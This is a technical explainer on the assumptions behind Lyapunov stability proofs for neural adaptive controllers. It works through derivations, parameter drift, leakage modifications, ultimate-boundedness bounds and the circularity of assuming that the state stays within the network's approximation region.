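# The hidden assumptions inside Lyapunov guarantees for neural adaptive controllers

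## How a neural adaptive controller works and what its stability proof says

A neural adaptive controller is a feedback controller containing a neural network that keeps learning while the controller steers a machine. Control engineers call the machine the plant, and it may be a robot arm, a satellite or an aircraft. Many of these controllers come with a mathematical proof that the plant will stay close to its intended motion and that the network's weights will stay within limits. The proof usually follows a method that Alexander Lyapunov published in 1892. It depends on assumptions about the plant, the network and the signals between them, and an engineer can check only some of these before switching the controller on.

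A feedback controller measures what the plant is doing, compares this with the desired motion (the reference), and computes its next command from the difference (the tracking error). An ordinary controller computes that command using fixed numbers called gains, which work well as long as the plant behaves roughly as the designer expected.

High-performance aircraft met such a wide range of flight conditions that constant gains would have confined them to a small part of it, so engineers in the 1950s looked for autopilots that would adjust their own gains in flight (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*). An early scheme, the MIT rule of 1958, moved each gain in whatever direction reduced the squared error, which is gradient descent carried out in real time. It could go unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measured error.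 From the 1960s onwards, researchers started from a stability proof and chose the rule for changing the gains so that the proof would hold. Neural controllers are designed the same way, with network weights in place of a handful of gains. Their proofs also have the same two aims, which are to show that everything that varies in the system stays bounded and that the error goes to zero, or at least into some bounded set (*Regret Analysis*, 2025).

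### Lyapunov's picture

A ball rolling in a bowl with some friction will come to rest at the bottom. We can know this without calculating its path, because friction keeps draining its energy and the energy is lowest there. Lyapunov's method applies the same reasoning to any system of differential equations. We look for a function V of the system's state that is zero at the desired point and positive everywhere else, and show that V falls along every possible motion. V need not be a physical energy. *Adaptive Control*, a lecture course by the Boeing engineer Lavretsky, draws V as a bowl whose contour lines the state crosses on its way down.

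With a learning controller, the state includes the weights as well as the tracking error. V depends on both, so it can fall even while one part of it rises. Real systems also have disturbances, which keep the state moving around near equilibrium instead of settling there. V is then guaranteed to fall only when the state is far enough from equilibrium, so the most one can prove is that the state ends up in a certain region and stays there.

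### The proof for a plant with one variable

The standard argument fits on a page when the plant has a single variable x, say the roll rate of an aircraft. Let a prime mark a rate of change over time. The plant is

(1) x′ = f(x) + u

where u is the controller's command and f is an unknown function that stands for drag, friction and whatever else acts on the plant. The reference is x_d and the tracking error is e = x − x_d. The network enters through the next line:

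(2) f(x) = W\*ᵀφ(x) + ε(x)

Here φ(x) is a list of fixed functions, for instance bell-shaped bumps spread over the range of x, and W\*ᵀφ(x) is their weighted sum. W\* holds the ideal weights, the constant weights with which the sum comes closest to f. What remains is the reconstruction error ε(x), and the proof supposes that its size never exceeds some number ε̄. Nobody knows W\*. The controller works with its current weights Ŵ and sends the command

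(3) u = x_d′ − k e − Ŵᵀφ(x)

The first term moves the plant along with the reference, the second pushes back against the error with gain k, and the third cancels the network's current guess at f. Putting (2) and (3) into (1), and writing W̃ = W\* − Ŵ for the weight error, gives

(4) e′ = −k e + W̃ᵀφ(x) + ε(x)

With perfect weights and no reconstruction error, e would simply decay at the rate k. The weights are not perfect, and they change by the rule

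(5) Ŵ′ = γ(φ(x) e − σŴ)

The number γ is the learning rate. If x runs above its reference, the network has probably underestimated f, so the first term raises the weights of those bumps that are active at the current x. The second term is a leak. It pulls every weight towards zero at a rate set by σ, and control engineers call it sigma-modification. For the Lyapunov function take

(6) V = e²/2 + |W̃|²/(2γ)

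which is zero only when both the tracking error and the weight error vanish. Its rate of change is e e′ + W̃ᵀW̃′/γ. Since W\* is constant, W̃′ is just −Ŵ′, and substituting (4) and (5) produces five terms. Two of them, e W̃ᵀφ and −W̃ᵀφ e, cancel. This cancellation is the reason for the form of (5): the product of error and unknown weight error could have either sign, so the designer chooses the update law that removes it. What is left is

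(7) V′ = −k e² + e ε + σW̃ᵀŴ

The first term is safely negative. The other two need a bound, and the tool for both is the elementary fact that a product ab is never more than a²/2 + b²/2. Suitably scaled, it gives e ε ≤ k e²/2 + ε̄²/(2k), so half of the good term pays for the reconstruction error and a constant remains. In the leak term, replace Ŵ by W\* − W̃. Then W̃ᵀŴ = W̃ᵀW\* − |W̃|², which is at most |W\*|²/2 − |W̃|²/2. Collecting everything,

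V′ ≤ −k e²/2 − σ|W̃|²/2 + ε̄²/(2k) + σ|W\*|²/2

The two negative terms are the two halves of V, multiplied by k and by σγ. Using the smaller of these factors for both yields the inequality on which the guarantee rests:

(8) V′ ≤ −αV + c, with α = min(k, σγ) and c = ε̄²/(2k) + σ|W\*|²/2

V must fall whenever it is larger than c/α. V(t) is at most V(0) exp(−αt) + c/α, so the effect of the starting error fades exponentially and leaves a residue of at most c/α. Since e²/2 is part of V, the tracking error ends up no larger than about √(2c/α). The weight error has a similar limit, √(2γc/α).

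This pattern is common. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (Karafyllis and Krstic, 2024) obtains the same inequality for a plant with one unknown parameter, and *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) uses the same leak to keep a network's weights bounded.

### What the leak prevents, and what it costs

When σ is zero, (7) becomes V′ = −k e² + e ε, which is certain to be negative only when |e| exceeds ε̄/k. On a plane with the tracking error on the horizontal axis and the weight error on the vertical axis, the region where V might rise is an oval around the origin with the leak, but an unbounded vertical strip without it. Inside the strip, the weight error can grow forever without contradicting the proof. Engineers call this growth parameter drift.

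In *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) work through the derivation without the leak. They conclude from the strip that the tracking error stays bounded, then warn that the weights may drift. The conclusion about the tracking error seems too quick. The boundedness theorem in *Neural Network Control of Robot Manipulators and Nonlinear Systems*, by Lewis, Jagannathan and Yeşildirek, requires V′ to be negative everywhere outside a ball in the full state space, which includes the weights. The strip is endless, so no ball can contain it. If the weight error has grown very large inside the strip, equation (4) allows it to drive the tracking error far outside.

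Karafyllis and Krstic show the drift in a small simulation. Their plant is x′ = θx + u + d, with θ = 3 unknown to the controller and a disturbance d = 2 sin(πt) in place of ε. The reference is zero, so the update law without a leak is θ̂′ = 10x², which is never negative. The disturbance keeps x from settling at zero, so the estimate θ̂ keeps rising and the command slowly grows with it. An operator who watches only the tracking error might not notice the drift. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (Karafyllis, Krstic and Aslanidis, 2024) gives a larger example, in which the controller's four adapted numbers grow without bound under a persistent disturbance while the plant's outputs stay very well regulated.

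The leak stops the growth, but in this simulation it also keeps x from settling at zero, even without a disturbance. The plant is unstable, and the estimate has to stay near 2 to hold it. The leak keeps pulling the estimate down, and only a non-zero x pushes it back up. For the settings in the simulation, Karafyllis and Krstic's formula for the resting points puts x at about 0.31, against a starting value of 0.5. The offset grows with the unknown θ, so the designer cannot work it out in advance. With no leak and no disturbance, the same controller would have brought x to zero.

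On a simulated NASA transport aircraft, Emami and colleagues measured a mean error in pitch rate of 2.78 × 10⁻⁴ with the plain update law and 4.45 × 10⁻⁴, or 60 per cent more, with a small leak. The weights appeared to converge without the leak, so it was not needed to prevent drift in that run. To make the weights drift in this simulation, the researchers raised the number of neurons from 20 to 70.

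Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* that the leak (sigma-modification) is the same operation as L2 regularisation, the machine-learning penalty on large weights that helps to prevent overfitting. They draw a similar parallel between projection, the main alternative to the leak, and projected gradient descent.

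Projection keeps the weights inside a region that the designer fixes beforehand, usually a ball around zero. Inside the ball, the update law is (5) without the leak. In the version Lavretsky describes, a thin shell surrounds the ball. Within the shell, the outward part of each update shrinks, reaching zero at the outer edge, while inward and sideways movement is unchanged. The proof still holds if the ideal weights W\* lie inside the ball, because every outward step that projection suppresses would have led away from them. V′ is then no larger than it would be without projection, and the weights stay bounded by construction. But the designer has to know a ball that contains W\*. Projection can keep the weights from reaching the values the controller needs if the ball is too small, and a very large ball guarantees only a very large bound on the weights.

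Two other remedies also have weaknesses. A dead-zone switches learning off while the error is small, but its threshold depends on ε̄, which is generally unknown. The e-modification multiplies the leak by |e|, so the pull towards zero fades as tracking improves. In the aircraft simulation, it gave a pitch-rate error of 3.31 × 10⁻⁴, the lowest of the three modifications Emami and colleagues tried but still higher than the error with no modification.

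### Where the assumptions enter

Every line of the derivation that looks like bookkeeping also says something about the machine.

| Line | What it assumes | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | The command acts on x at once, and x is the whole state: there are no unmodelled dynamics | The plant has further states that V does not include |
| (1) | The designer knows the input gain, here exactly 1 | The cancellation behind (4) is incomplete, or has the wrong sign |
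| (1) and (3) | The actuator can deliver any command: it has no limits | The plant receives something other than (3), and (4) is false for as long as that lasts |
| (2) | ε is bounded by ε̄ on a region, and x stays in that region | The constant c no longer covers the reconstruction error |
| (2), and the step to (7) | The ideal weights are constant and bounded | V′ gains an extra term, W̃ᵀW\*′/γ |
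| (3) and (5) | The sensors deliver the full state exactly | The controller acts on, and learns from, the wrong e and φ |

Some of these assumptions can fail without much harm. Suppose the ideal weights change slowly, as when an aircraft burns fuel. This adds a term to V′, which the same inequality as before bounds by a part that the leak offsets and a constant that increases c. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how fast the plant changes. A sudden change, such as damage to a wing, abruptly raises V, which then has to decrease again. An outside disturbance that varies with time is also tolerable as long as it is bounded, because one can count it as part of ε.

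In the first three rows, by contrast, the failure changes the form of equation (4) rather than just adding to a constant. If the plant were x′ = f(x) − u, the term −k e would become +k e, and the controller would drive the error away from zero faster as the error grew. A proof doesn't always require full knowledge of the input gain. Lavretsky leaves its size unknown, but its sign appears in the update law, so the designer must know the sign. No comparable adjustment in (8) handles an actuator at its limit or a flexible wing that the model treats as rigid.

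The inequality, which comes from the continuous-time proof, sets no upper limit on the gains. If k and γ are raised together, α grows while c does not, so the guaranteed error shrinks towards zero. In practice, Emami and colleagues warn that very fast learning saturates actuators and excites unmodelled dynamics, both of which line (1) leaves out. Nearly every real controller is digital and updates its weights in steps, and the discrete-time version of the proof does limit the learning rate. In that version, the term that should make V fall has a coefficient that shrinks as the learning rate rises and becomes negative if the rate is too high.

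The table does not include persistence of excitation, a well-known condition that requires the signals to keep varying enough, in every time window, to reveal every unknown parameter. Lines (1) to (8) do not use it. It is needed only for the weights to converge to W\*, and good tracking does not depend on that convergence. In one of Lavretsky's simulations of a nonlinear plant with one variable, the plant follows its reference well while the estimated parameters remain far from the true ones. Good tracking therefore does not show that the network has learned what the plant is like.

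### What kind of stability this is

"Stable" has several meanings in this literature, and the differences decide what a proof is worth to someone standing next to the machine.

*Stability* in Lyapunov's sense means the state stays as close to the desired point as one likes, provided it starts close enough. *Asymptotic stability* adds that the state converges to the point. Lewis and colleagues consider both too strong to expect of a working controller, because an unknown disturbance will push the state away from the point however close it starts. They settle for *uniform ultimate boundedness*, or UUB: for every starting state in some compact set (here, a closed and bounded region), there is a bound B and a time T such that the state stays within B of the desired point from T onwards. "Uniform" means T does not depend on the starting time. Inequality (8) is a UUB result.

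UUB is much weaker than it sounds in one respect, because starting closer to the target does not make B any smaller. Lavretsky gives a two-variable example in which V falls everywhere outside a circle of radius 3 around the target and rises inside it. Even a state that starts very close to the target therefore moves away until it is 3 units from it, yet the system still meets the definition of UUB.

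One can prove that the error converges to zero by assuming more. With ε = 0 and no leak, (7) reduces to V′ = −k e². V never rises, so the error and the weights stay bounded, and Barbalat's lemma then shows that e goes to zero. The other option is to add a sliding-mode term to the command, which pushes against the error with a fixed force however small the error is. A force of at least ε̄ is enough to overcome the reconstruction error, but the designer has to know ε̄ and needs an actuator that can reverse direction instantly. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control* (2024) proves asymptotic tracking for a controller with the sliding-mode term, and UUB for the same controller with a leak instead. In a simulation with the leak, the tracking error eventually settled within a bound of 0.15, but it was larger before that, and its root mean square was 0.269.

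Even in the ideal case, only the tracking error converges. The weights may stop anywhere, because V′ is zero whenever e is zero, whatever the value of W̃. The system as a whole is therefore not asymptotically stable. Karafyllis and Krstic complain that many papers on adaptive control prove that all solutions are bounded and that the output goes to zero, and then call the result "global asymptotic stability". Readers have to check the proof to find out what it establishes.

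A *global* stability result holds from every starting state. Neural controllers rarely have one, because the bound ε̄ in line (2) applies only on a limited region. By (8), V stays below the larger of V(0) and c/α, so the proof is sound if all the states with V below that level lie inside the region where the network approximates f. A *semi-global* result means that the designer can meet this condition for any bounded set of starting states, however large, by tuning the gains to that set, often with a bigger network as well. Once the gains are fixed, the guarantee covers only the set for which they were chosen, and it no longer applies if a gust pushes the plant outside that set.

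## The 1996 robot-arm controller and what "ultimately bounded" promises

Lines (1) to (8) deal with one variable and a network whose bumps stay fixed. A robot arm has several joints that disturb one another, and a multilayer network also adjusts an inner layer of weights, which in effect reshapes the bumps. *Multilayer neural-net robot controller with guaranteed tracking performance* (Lewis, Yesildirek and Liu, 1996) proves the same kind of bound for this harder case. Its controller works on any arm built of rigid links in series. The network's weights start at zero and need no prior training, because an ordinary feedback loop controls the arm until the network has learned something. The theorem gives formulas for the limits on the tracking error and on the weights, so one can ask how large those limits are and whether a user could calculate them.

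### The control law

For an arm with joint angles q, the equation of motion is

(9) M(q)q″ + N(q, q′) + τ_d = τ

M is the inertia matrix, N combines gravity, friction and the forces that moving joints exert on each other, τ_d is an outside disturbance, and τ is the set of motor torques. The controller computes τ without being given M or N.

Torque changes a joint's acceleration, not its velocity, so the one-variable argument does not apply directly to the joint error. Here that error is e = q_d − q, reference minus measurement, the opposite sign to line (4). The proof works with a filtered error instead:

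(10) r = e′ + Λe

If r were zero, e would decay at the rate Λ. More generally, once the effect of the starting error has faded, a limit on r implies a limit on e that is Λ times smaller. In terms of r the arm obeys a first-order equation much like (4), and everything unknown about it collects in a single function f(x). The input x lists e, e′ and the reference with its first two derivatives, which makes ten numbers for an arm with two joints. The command is

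(11) τ = Ŵᵀs(Ûᵀx) + K r + K_z(|Ẑ| + Z_B) r

Û holds the inner weights, Ŵ the outer ones, and Ẑ stands for all of them together. The functions s are S-shaped. The first term is the network's estimate of f, and the second is conventional feedback on position and velocity. The third, the robustifying signal, is more feedback, with a gain that rises as the weights grow. Z_B is an upper limit on the size of the ideal weights, and the designer has to supply it. The weights change by

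(12) Ŵ′ = Γ₁(ŝ − DÛᵀx)rᵀ − κΓ₁|r|Ŵ

(13) Û′ = Γ₂x(DᵀŴr)ᵀ − κΓ₂|r|Û

where ŝ is the current output of the hidden layer, D is the matrix of its slopes, and Γ₁ and Γ₂ are learning rates. Take away the term with DÛᵀx and the two terms with κ, and what remains is backpropagation, with r in place of the output error. Nobody has to know the correct torque to train the network, since r is measurable.

### Why plain backpropagation is not enough

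Lewis, Liu and Yesildirek (1995), in *Neural net robot controller with guaranteed tracking performance*, had already shown that standard backpropagation inside a feedback loop can let the weights grow without bound if the network cannot reproduce the required function exactly, or if a bounded disturbance acts on the arm. Every real arm meets at least one of these conditions. The cause is the parameter drift described earlier. Persistently exciting signals would prevent it, but a working robot may not produce them. Lewis and colleagues point out in their book that bounded weights are enough in offline uses such as pattern recognition, because the surrounding system is stable anyway. In a feedback loop, however, the weights affect the commands sent to the motors.

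The terms with κ are a leak of the e-modification type, and they deal with the drift. The correction DÛᵀx has a different purpose. In (4) the unknown weight error W̃ appeared only as a factor, and the update law could cancel it. The error in the inner weights, Ũ = U\* − Û, sits inside the curved functions s. A Taylor expansion brings it out as DŨᵀx plus a remainder, but this also produces W̃ᵀDŨᵀx, a product of two unknown errors that no update law can cancel. Writing Ũ as U\* − Û splits the product in two. One part contains the known weights Û, and the correction in (12) cancels it. The other contains the constant U\*, so it grows only in proportion to W̃ and x. Whatever remains after the cancellations, called w, then satisfies

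(14) |w| ≤ C₀ + C₁|Z̃| + C₂|Z̃||r|

where Z̃ is the error in all the weights. C₀ is the sum of the reconstruction error, the disturbance and a constant from the Taylor remainder. The last term could overwhelm the ordinary feedback when the weight error is large. The robustifying signal outweighs it as long as K_z exceeds C₂.

Lewis and colleagues prove that unmodified backpropagation works in an ideal case with no reconstruction error, no disturbance and no Taylor remainder. They add that assuming no Taylor remainder amounts to assuming that f is linear, in which case a neural network would hardly be necessary.

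### The bounds

The Lyapunov function is rᵀMr/2 plus weight terms like the one in (6). Because M changes as the arm moves, V′ gains an extra term, but for a rigid arm this cancels exactly against the Coriolis and centripetal forces, which do no work. That step is sound physics and needs no numerical knowledge of the arm. The result is

V′ ≤ −|r|(K|r| + κ(|Z̃| − C₃/2)² − C₀ − κC₃²/4), with C₃ = Z_B + C₁/κ

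where K now means the smallest feedback gain. Apart from the case r = 0, V falls whenever either of these holds:

(15) |r| > (C₀ + κC₃²/4)/K

(16) |Z̃| > C₃/2 + √(C₀/κ + C₃²/4)

Lewis and colleagues treat the right-hand sides of (15) and (16) as "practical" bounds, meaning that r will never go far above (15). The proof guarantees somewhat less, because V can fall while r grows if the weight error shrinks enough to compensate. So r may exceed (15) by an amount that depends on the weight error and the learning rates. When r is zero, V stays constant however large the weight error is, because the leak term is multiplied by |r|. Strictly speaking, the proof shows that the weights stay bounded, but not that they ever come within (16).

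The book presents κ as trading tracking error against weight error, which is right for a simpler controller in the same book with only one layer of adjustable weights W. A smaller κ lowers that controller's limit on |r|, which is (κW_B²/4 + ε̄ + d_B)/K, where W_B bounds the ideal weights and d_B the disturbance. In the two-layer controller, C₃ contains C₁/κ, so a very small κ makes (15) larger again. The term κC₃²/4 is smallest at κ = C₁/Z_B, where it equals C₁Z_B. Once κ is set to that value, only a higher feedback gain lowers the bound further. Even with a perfect network and an undisturbed arm, the bound would stay above zero because the Taylor remainder keeps C₀ positive.

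### Which constants a user would know

The theorem assumes rigid links, exact measurements of every joint's position and velocity, and a reference whose position, velocity and acceleration are bounded. It also assumes limits on the quantities below.

| Constant | Meaning | Could a user know it? |
|---|---|---|
| K, K_z, Λ, κ, Γ₁, Γ₂ | Gains and learning rates | Yes, the user sets them |
| q_B | Limit on the reference and its first two derivatives | Yes, the user chooses the reference |
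| d_B | Largest disturbance | Roughly, from experience with the arm |
| ε̄ | Largest reconstruction error within a distance b_x of the origin | No, it depends on the unknown f |
| Z_B | Limit on the size of the ideal weights | No, although (11) contains it |
| C₀, C₁, C₂ | The constants in (14) | Only with Z_B, and for C₀ also ε̄ and d_B |

Lewis and colleagues say the assumption of bounded ideal weights holds in every practical situation. It seems reasonable that some limit exists, but the command (11) needs its value, and the theorem gives no way to find it. A cautious user could enter a very large number, but that would make the feedback gain very large too. The minimum sizes of K and K_z also depend on constants from the lower half of the table.

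Another assumption is that the initial error satisfies |r(0)| < (b_x − q_B)/(c₀ + c₂), where c₀ and c₂ follow from Λ. The book's simulation of the one-layer controller is described in enough detail to calculate what this requires. The two joints are to follow sin t and cos t, Λ is 5, and the arm starts at rest with both angles at zero. That makes |r(0)| about 5.1, so the network would have to approximate f out to a distance of about 19 from the origin, although the reference never goes beyond 1.7.

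According to the book, the designer doesn't need to determine these constants in practice. The condition means that the network should be large enough, and the designer finds the size by adding neurons in simulation until performance stops improving. This is sensible engineering, but it requires a simulation model of the arm, which the controller was meant to do without, and the designer is testing performance instead of verifying the theorem's condition.

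### The two-link simulation

Lewis and colleagues tried the two-layer controller on a simulated arm with two links, each 1 m long, and masses of 0.8 and 2.3 kg. The network had ten hidden neurons and started with zero weights. The settings were K = 20, Λ = 5, κ = 0.1 and learning rates of 50. The reference was exponential for one joint and sinusoidal for the other, and they switched it on at 0.1 seconds and off at 0.9 seconds to see how the controller coped with sudden commands. A jump has no finite velocity or acceleration, so the test went outside the theorem's assumptions at those two moments. They judged the tracking good from plots of the joint angles and found that the weights reached bounded values.

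This can't be compared with the proved bound, because the paper gives no values for ε̄, Z_B or the constants in (14). The one-layer bound allows a partial estimate. With K = 20 and κ = 0.1, also the settings in that simulation, the leak alone contributes W_B²/800 to the limit on |r|. If the network's fixed functions include the cosines through which gravity acts on such an arm, the ideal weights on them are the gravity torques. For point masses at the ends of the links, these are about 30 and 23 newton-metres at the first joint and 23 at the second, which gives the weights a norm of 44 before counting inertia or friction. The leak then contributes 2.4 to the limit on |r|, or about 28 degrees of joint angle, even with a perfect network and no disturbance. The reference swings only 57 degrees to either side.

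The actual errors were presumably far smaller. In the one-layer simulation, the arm tracked much better with the leak than with plain backpropagation, and the weights were smaller. Plain backpropagation's performance was "not bad", and its weights, though large, appeared to stay bounded. Feedback without any network also kept the errors bounded but tracked visibly worse. On the simulated NASA aircraft of the previous section, a leak made tracking worse, so neither result about the leak is general.

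### The one-variable bound in numbers

Inequality (8) shows where such large limits come from, because all its constants are open to view. Take k = 5, ε̄ = 0.1, σ = 0.1, γ = 10 and ideal weights of size 10. Then α = min(5, 0.1 × 10) = 1, and

c = 0.1²/(2 × 5) + 0.1 × 10²/2 = 0.001 + 5

so the tracking error ends up no larger than √(2 × 5.001), or about 3.2. If the weights were ideal, (4) would hold the error to ε̄/k = 0.02, less than a hundredth of that. Nearly all of c comes from the leak. The reconstruction error, which is usually what a reader worries about in a neural network, contributes one part in five thousand.

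If the bumps are normalised so that |φ(x)| never exceeds 1, as is common, the unknown function f is at most 10.1 in size. With the network switched off, feedback alone then holds the error to 10.1/5, or about 2.0, so the guarantee for the learning controller is weaker than the guarantee for the same controller without its network. The limit on the weight error, √(2γc/α), is no better, since it equals 10.0, the weight error of an untrained network with all its weights at zero.

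Setting σ = 0.001 and γ = 5000 raises α to 5 and lowers c to 0.051, which shrinks the limit on the tracking error to about 0.14 but leaves the limit on the weight error at about 10. The learning rate is now 500 times higher. For a fixed φ of size 1, lines (4) and (5) describe a kind of oscillator. With the earlier settings, a disturbance dies away before it completes a single swing, but with the new ones the error and the weights oscillate at about 11 cycles a second, and each cycle is still nearly two-thirds the size of the one before. Oscillations this fast may excite dynamics that line (1) leaves out. Lowering the guaranteed error to 0.03, close to the 0.02 for ideal weights, would require a learning rate of 200,000 by the same formula.

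### A true bound that tells the user little

These figures show how an ultimate bound can be correct but uninformative. A user who needs an accuracy of 0.1 can't tell from a limit of 3.2 whether the controller will achieve it. The user can't even calculate the 3.2, because it depends on |W\*|, which is unknown, so the user knows only that some limit exists.

Until the error reaches its ultimate bound, the only limit the proof gives depends on the starting value of V, which includes the unknown initial weight error divided by the learning rate. The arm could swing into its own base during this period without contradicting the theorem, provided the swing stayed below that early limit. The control theorist Brian Anderson has noted that in adaptive control generally, a theorem that guarantees bounded signals still permits a transient large enough to destroy the plant.

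One reply is that bounds describe the worst case. Each step of the derivation allows for the least favourable combination of signals, and these combinations need not occur together. Suppose that the one-variable plant holds still at a point where the network has to supply the full 10 units and the reconstruction error is 0.1. Setting the rates of change in (4) and (5) to zero gives e = 10.1/(k + 1/σ). The error is then 0.67 at the first settings, where the proof guarantees only that it will stay within 3.2, and 0.010 at the second, where the guarantee is 0.14. With the network off, the error would be 2.0, so the network cuts it to a third or much less. The reply is therefore a fair defence of the controller but a weaker one of the theorem, because the evidence for good performance comes from a separate calculation, on a plant whose f we happened to know.

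Lewis and colleagues emphasise that the designer can make the error bound as small as desired by raising a certain feedback gain, and (15) does shrink in proportion to 1/K if nothing else changes. But the limit with the network off, which is 10.1/k in the one-variable example, shrinks in the same way, so this accuracy comes from the feedback loop and does not require learning. On a real arm, the gain can only be raised so far because motors have limited torque, sensors are noisy and links bend.

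### Removing the weights from the bound

The remaining option is to change the controller so that the bound no longer depends on the ideal weights, or goes to zero. In *A NN Controller and Tracking Error Bound for Robotic Manipulators*, Li and Wang object to the 1996 design's trade-off between tracking error and weight error. Their controller has no leak and stops learning whenever |r| is below (ε̄ + d_B)/K. They prove that r converges into that region regardless of the weight error. Their simulation of a two-link arm used K = 25 and a disturbance of size 0.2. If the reconstruction error were negligible, the limit on r would be 0.008, which at their setting of Λ = 6 corresponds to less than a tenth of a degree of joint angle.

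This figure is much more useful, but the weights now appear in the command instead. Outside the dead-zone, Li and Wang add a force that switches with the sign of the error, and its size is proportional to the current weights plus assumed limits on the ideal ones. The designer needs those limits, as well as ε̄ and d_B to set the threshold. Generous limits make the force large, and it jumps to its full size as soon as r leaves the dead-zone.

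Hayakawa's *A New Characterization on the Approximation of Nonlinear Functions via Neural Networks* looks at the reconstruction error instead. The usual proofs use only its largest value over a region, which forces the designer to add a leak that Hayakawa considers a source of conservative results. If the target is a fixed equilibrium at zero, a network can also approximate the slope of f. Its error is then bounded in proportion to the distance from the target, which in the one-variable case means |ε| ≤ m|e| for some m. With no leak, (7) becomes V′ ≤ −(k − m)e², so the tracking error goes to zero whenever k exceeds m. The controller is the standard one, and only the assumption about ε has changed. That assumption excludes any disturbance that persists at the target. The result also covers only holding a plant at rest, whereas a robot arm usually has to follow a moving reference.

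For moving references, the RISE method (robust integral of the sign of the error) can bring the tracking error to zero when combined with a multilayer network. Its command is continuous, so it avoids the instant reversals of the sliding-mode term described earlier. The command contains the integral over time of β sgn(r), where sgn(r) is +1 or −1 according to the sign of the filtered error r. This integral rises or falls at the rate β and never jumps. It must be able to change faster than the force that the network fails to cancel, whereas a sliding-mode term must be stronger than that force.

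The method replaces limits on the size of the residual with limits on how fast it changes. The disturbance and its first two derivatives must be bounded, and the reference needs four bounded derivatives. Friction must be a smooth function of velocity, although the usual model of a robot joint has friction jump when the joint reverses direction. The designer has to set the gain β above a sum of bounds that involve the ideal weights, and the projection in the update law also needs a bound on those weights. The result is semi-global. RISE feedback alone would drive the error to zero on the same class of machines. Engineers add the network to try to reduce transients and control effort, but the convergence theorem guarantees neither reduction.

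## The bounded reconstruction error and the region it depends on

In the one-variable example, the reconstruction error contributed only one part in five thousand of the constant c. That small share can mislead, because the bound ε̄ holds only while the plant's state stays inside a particular region. Outside that region, ε̄ no longer bounds the network's error, and inequality (8) fails.

### What the approximation theorem guarantees

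Control engineers take the existence of ε̄ from the universal approximation theorem. Panagi and Polycarpou (2008), in *Decentralized Adaptive Approximation Based Control With Safety Scheme Outside the Approximation Region*, state it in the form that suits a controller. Let f be a continuous function on a compact set D, and choose any accuracy ε̄ above zero. Then there are finitely many basis functions φ and constant, bounded weights W\* such that

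(17) |f(x) − W\*ᵀφ(x)| < ε̄ for every x in D

A version by the mathematician Allan Pinkus covers networks with one hidden layer whose neurons use any continuous function other than a polynomial.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist. It does not give their values or the number of neurons, nor does it guarantee that an update law such as (5) will find them. It also fixes D and ε̄ before the network, so an engineer who instead starts with 20 neurons gets some ε̄ on D but cannot calculate it without knowing f.

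The theorem gives no error bound outside D. A finite sum of bell-shaped functions approaches zero far from their centres, so it cannot approximate even f(x) = x² over the whole real line. In a related problem, *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) approximates its function on a compact subset of the possible inputs, because the full set is open and the theorem does not apply to it.

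Sometimes one can construct the region in advance. *Approximation and Controllability of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2026) considers a plant over a finite time, with commands no larger than a fixed limit. It builds a compact set that contains every state the plant could reach under those conditions before applying Pinkus's theorem. The designer of an adaptive controller can't construct the region this way, because the controller usually runs indefinitely and its commands depend on weights that are unknown beforehand.

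### The circle

The stability proof uses ε̄ to show that the tracking error stays bounded, which keeps the state near the reference and hence inside D. But ε̄ is a valid bound only if the state stays inside D, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

A small example shows how the state can leave the region the network covers and then diverge. Let f(x) = x³, hold the reference at zero, and keep the earlier gain k = 5 and learning rate γ = 10. The bumps cover the interval from −3 to 3, normalised as before so that |φ(x)| never exceeds 1. The plant starts at x = 2.5 with all weights at zero. Feedback pulls it back with a strength of 12.5 while f pushes it out with 15.6, so it moves outwards. At this learning rate the network's output can grow by only 25 to 30 units a second, and x passes 3 after about a tenth of a second. Beyond 3 the bumps fade while x³ keeps growing, and the solution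 goes to infinity roughly a tenth of a second later. With k = 10 the plant would have moved inwards from the start.

*Analysis on existence of compact set in neural network control* (Zou, Ahn and Xiang, 2020) examines whether such a region exists. A proof is incomplete if it assumes the region exists without showing it, but the controller may still be stable, since it may have a correct proof under stricter conditions. Readers should therefore check how a paper establishes the region before relying on its guarantee.

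The assumption remains common. In *Neural Network Adaptive Control with Long Short-Term Memory* (2023), Inanc, Gurses and colleagues extend the 1996 robot-arm design to a wider class of plants. They assume a region of known radius and known limits on both the reconstruction error inside it and the ideal weights. They describe the assumption about the weights as necessary and standard. As with the 1996 controller, a designer would rarely know these limits.

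Physical limits on how far and fast a machine can move only partly justify assuming that its state stays in the region. In *Adaptive Neural Control with Desired Approximation*, Sun and Zou (2025) accept that physical constraints and safety limits usually confine the state, but say that, in theory, many published works have to assume bounded states in order to prove that states are bounded. In practice, an arm's end stops limit its joint angles, but a controller that relies on them has already failed at its task. The stops also don't limit speed, which is usually part of the state, and hitting one adds a sudden force that the model of the arm leaves out.

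### Closing the circle

A sound proof fixes the region D first and then shows that the state can't reach its edge. In the earlier example, k = 5, γ = 10, σ = 0.1, ε̄ = 0.1 and the ideal weights have size 10. The tracking error and all the weights start at zero, so V(0) = |W\*|²/(2γ) = 5, and the level c/α is 5.001. As long as the state is inside D, V therefore stays at or below 5.001, and |e| never exceeds √(2 × 5.001), or about 3.2. D must contain every state within that distance of the reference.

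Suppose the reference stays between −1 and 1, and D runs from −4.2 to 4.2. If the state ever left D, it would have to reach the edge for the first time at some moment. Inequality (8) would hold up to that moment, so the state would be at most 4.17 from zero, which contradicts its being at the edge. The state therefore never leaves D. A plant that starts with a tracking error of 2 has V(0) = 7, which allows errors of up to 3.7, so it needs a wider region.

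In this example V′ is negative whenever |e| exceeds √(2c/k), or 1.4. This does not guarantee that |e| stays within 1.4, because V can fall while |e| grows, as with the robot arm. A designer who used 1.4 as the bound on |e| would choose a smaller region, from about −2.4 to 2.4, and the proof would not cover that choice.

*Memory Augmented Neural Network Adaptive Controllers* (2019) accounts for the weights by requiring three terms to add up to less than the squared radius of the region: the squared limit on the tracking error, a scaled squared limit on the weight error, and an allowance for sudden jumps in the ideal weights. The paper meets this condition with a large enough feedback gain, but the result applies only when the starting errors and weights are within stated limits.

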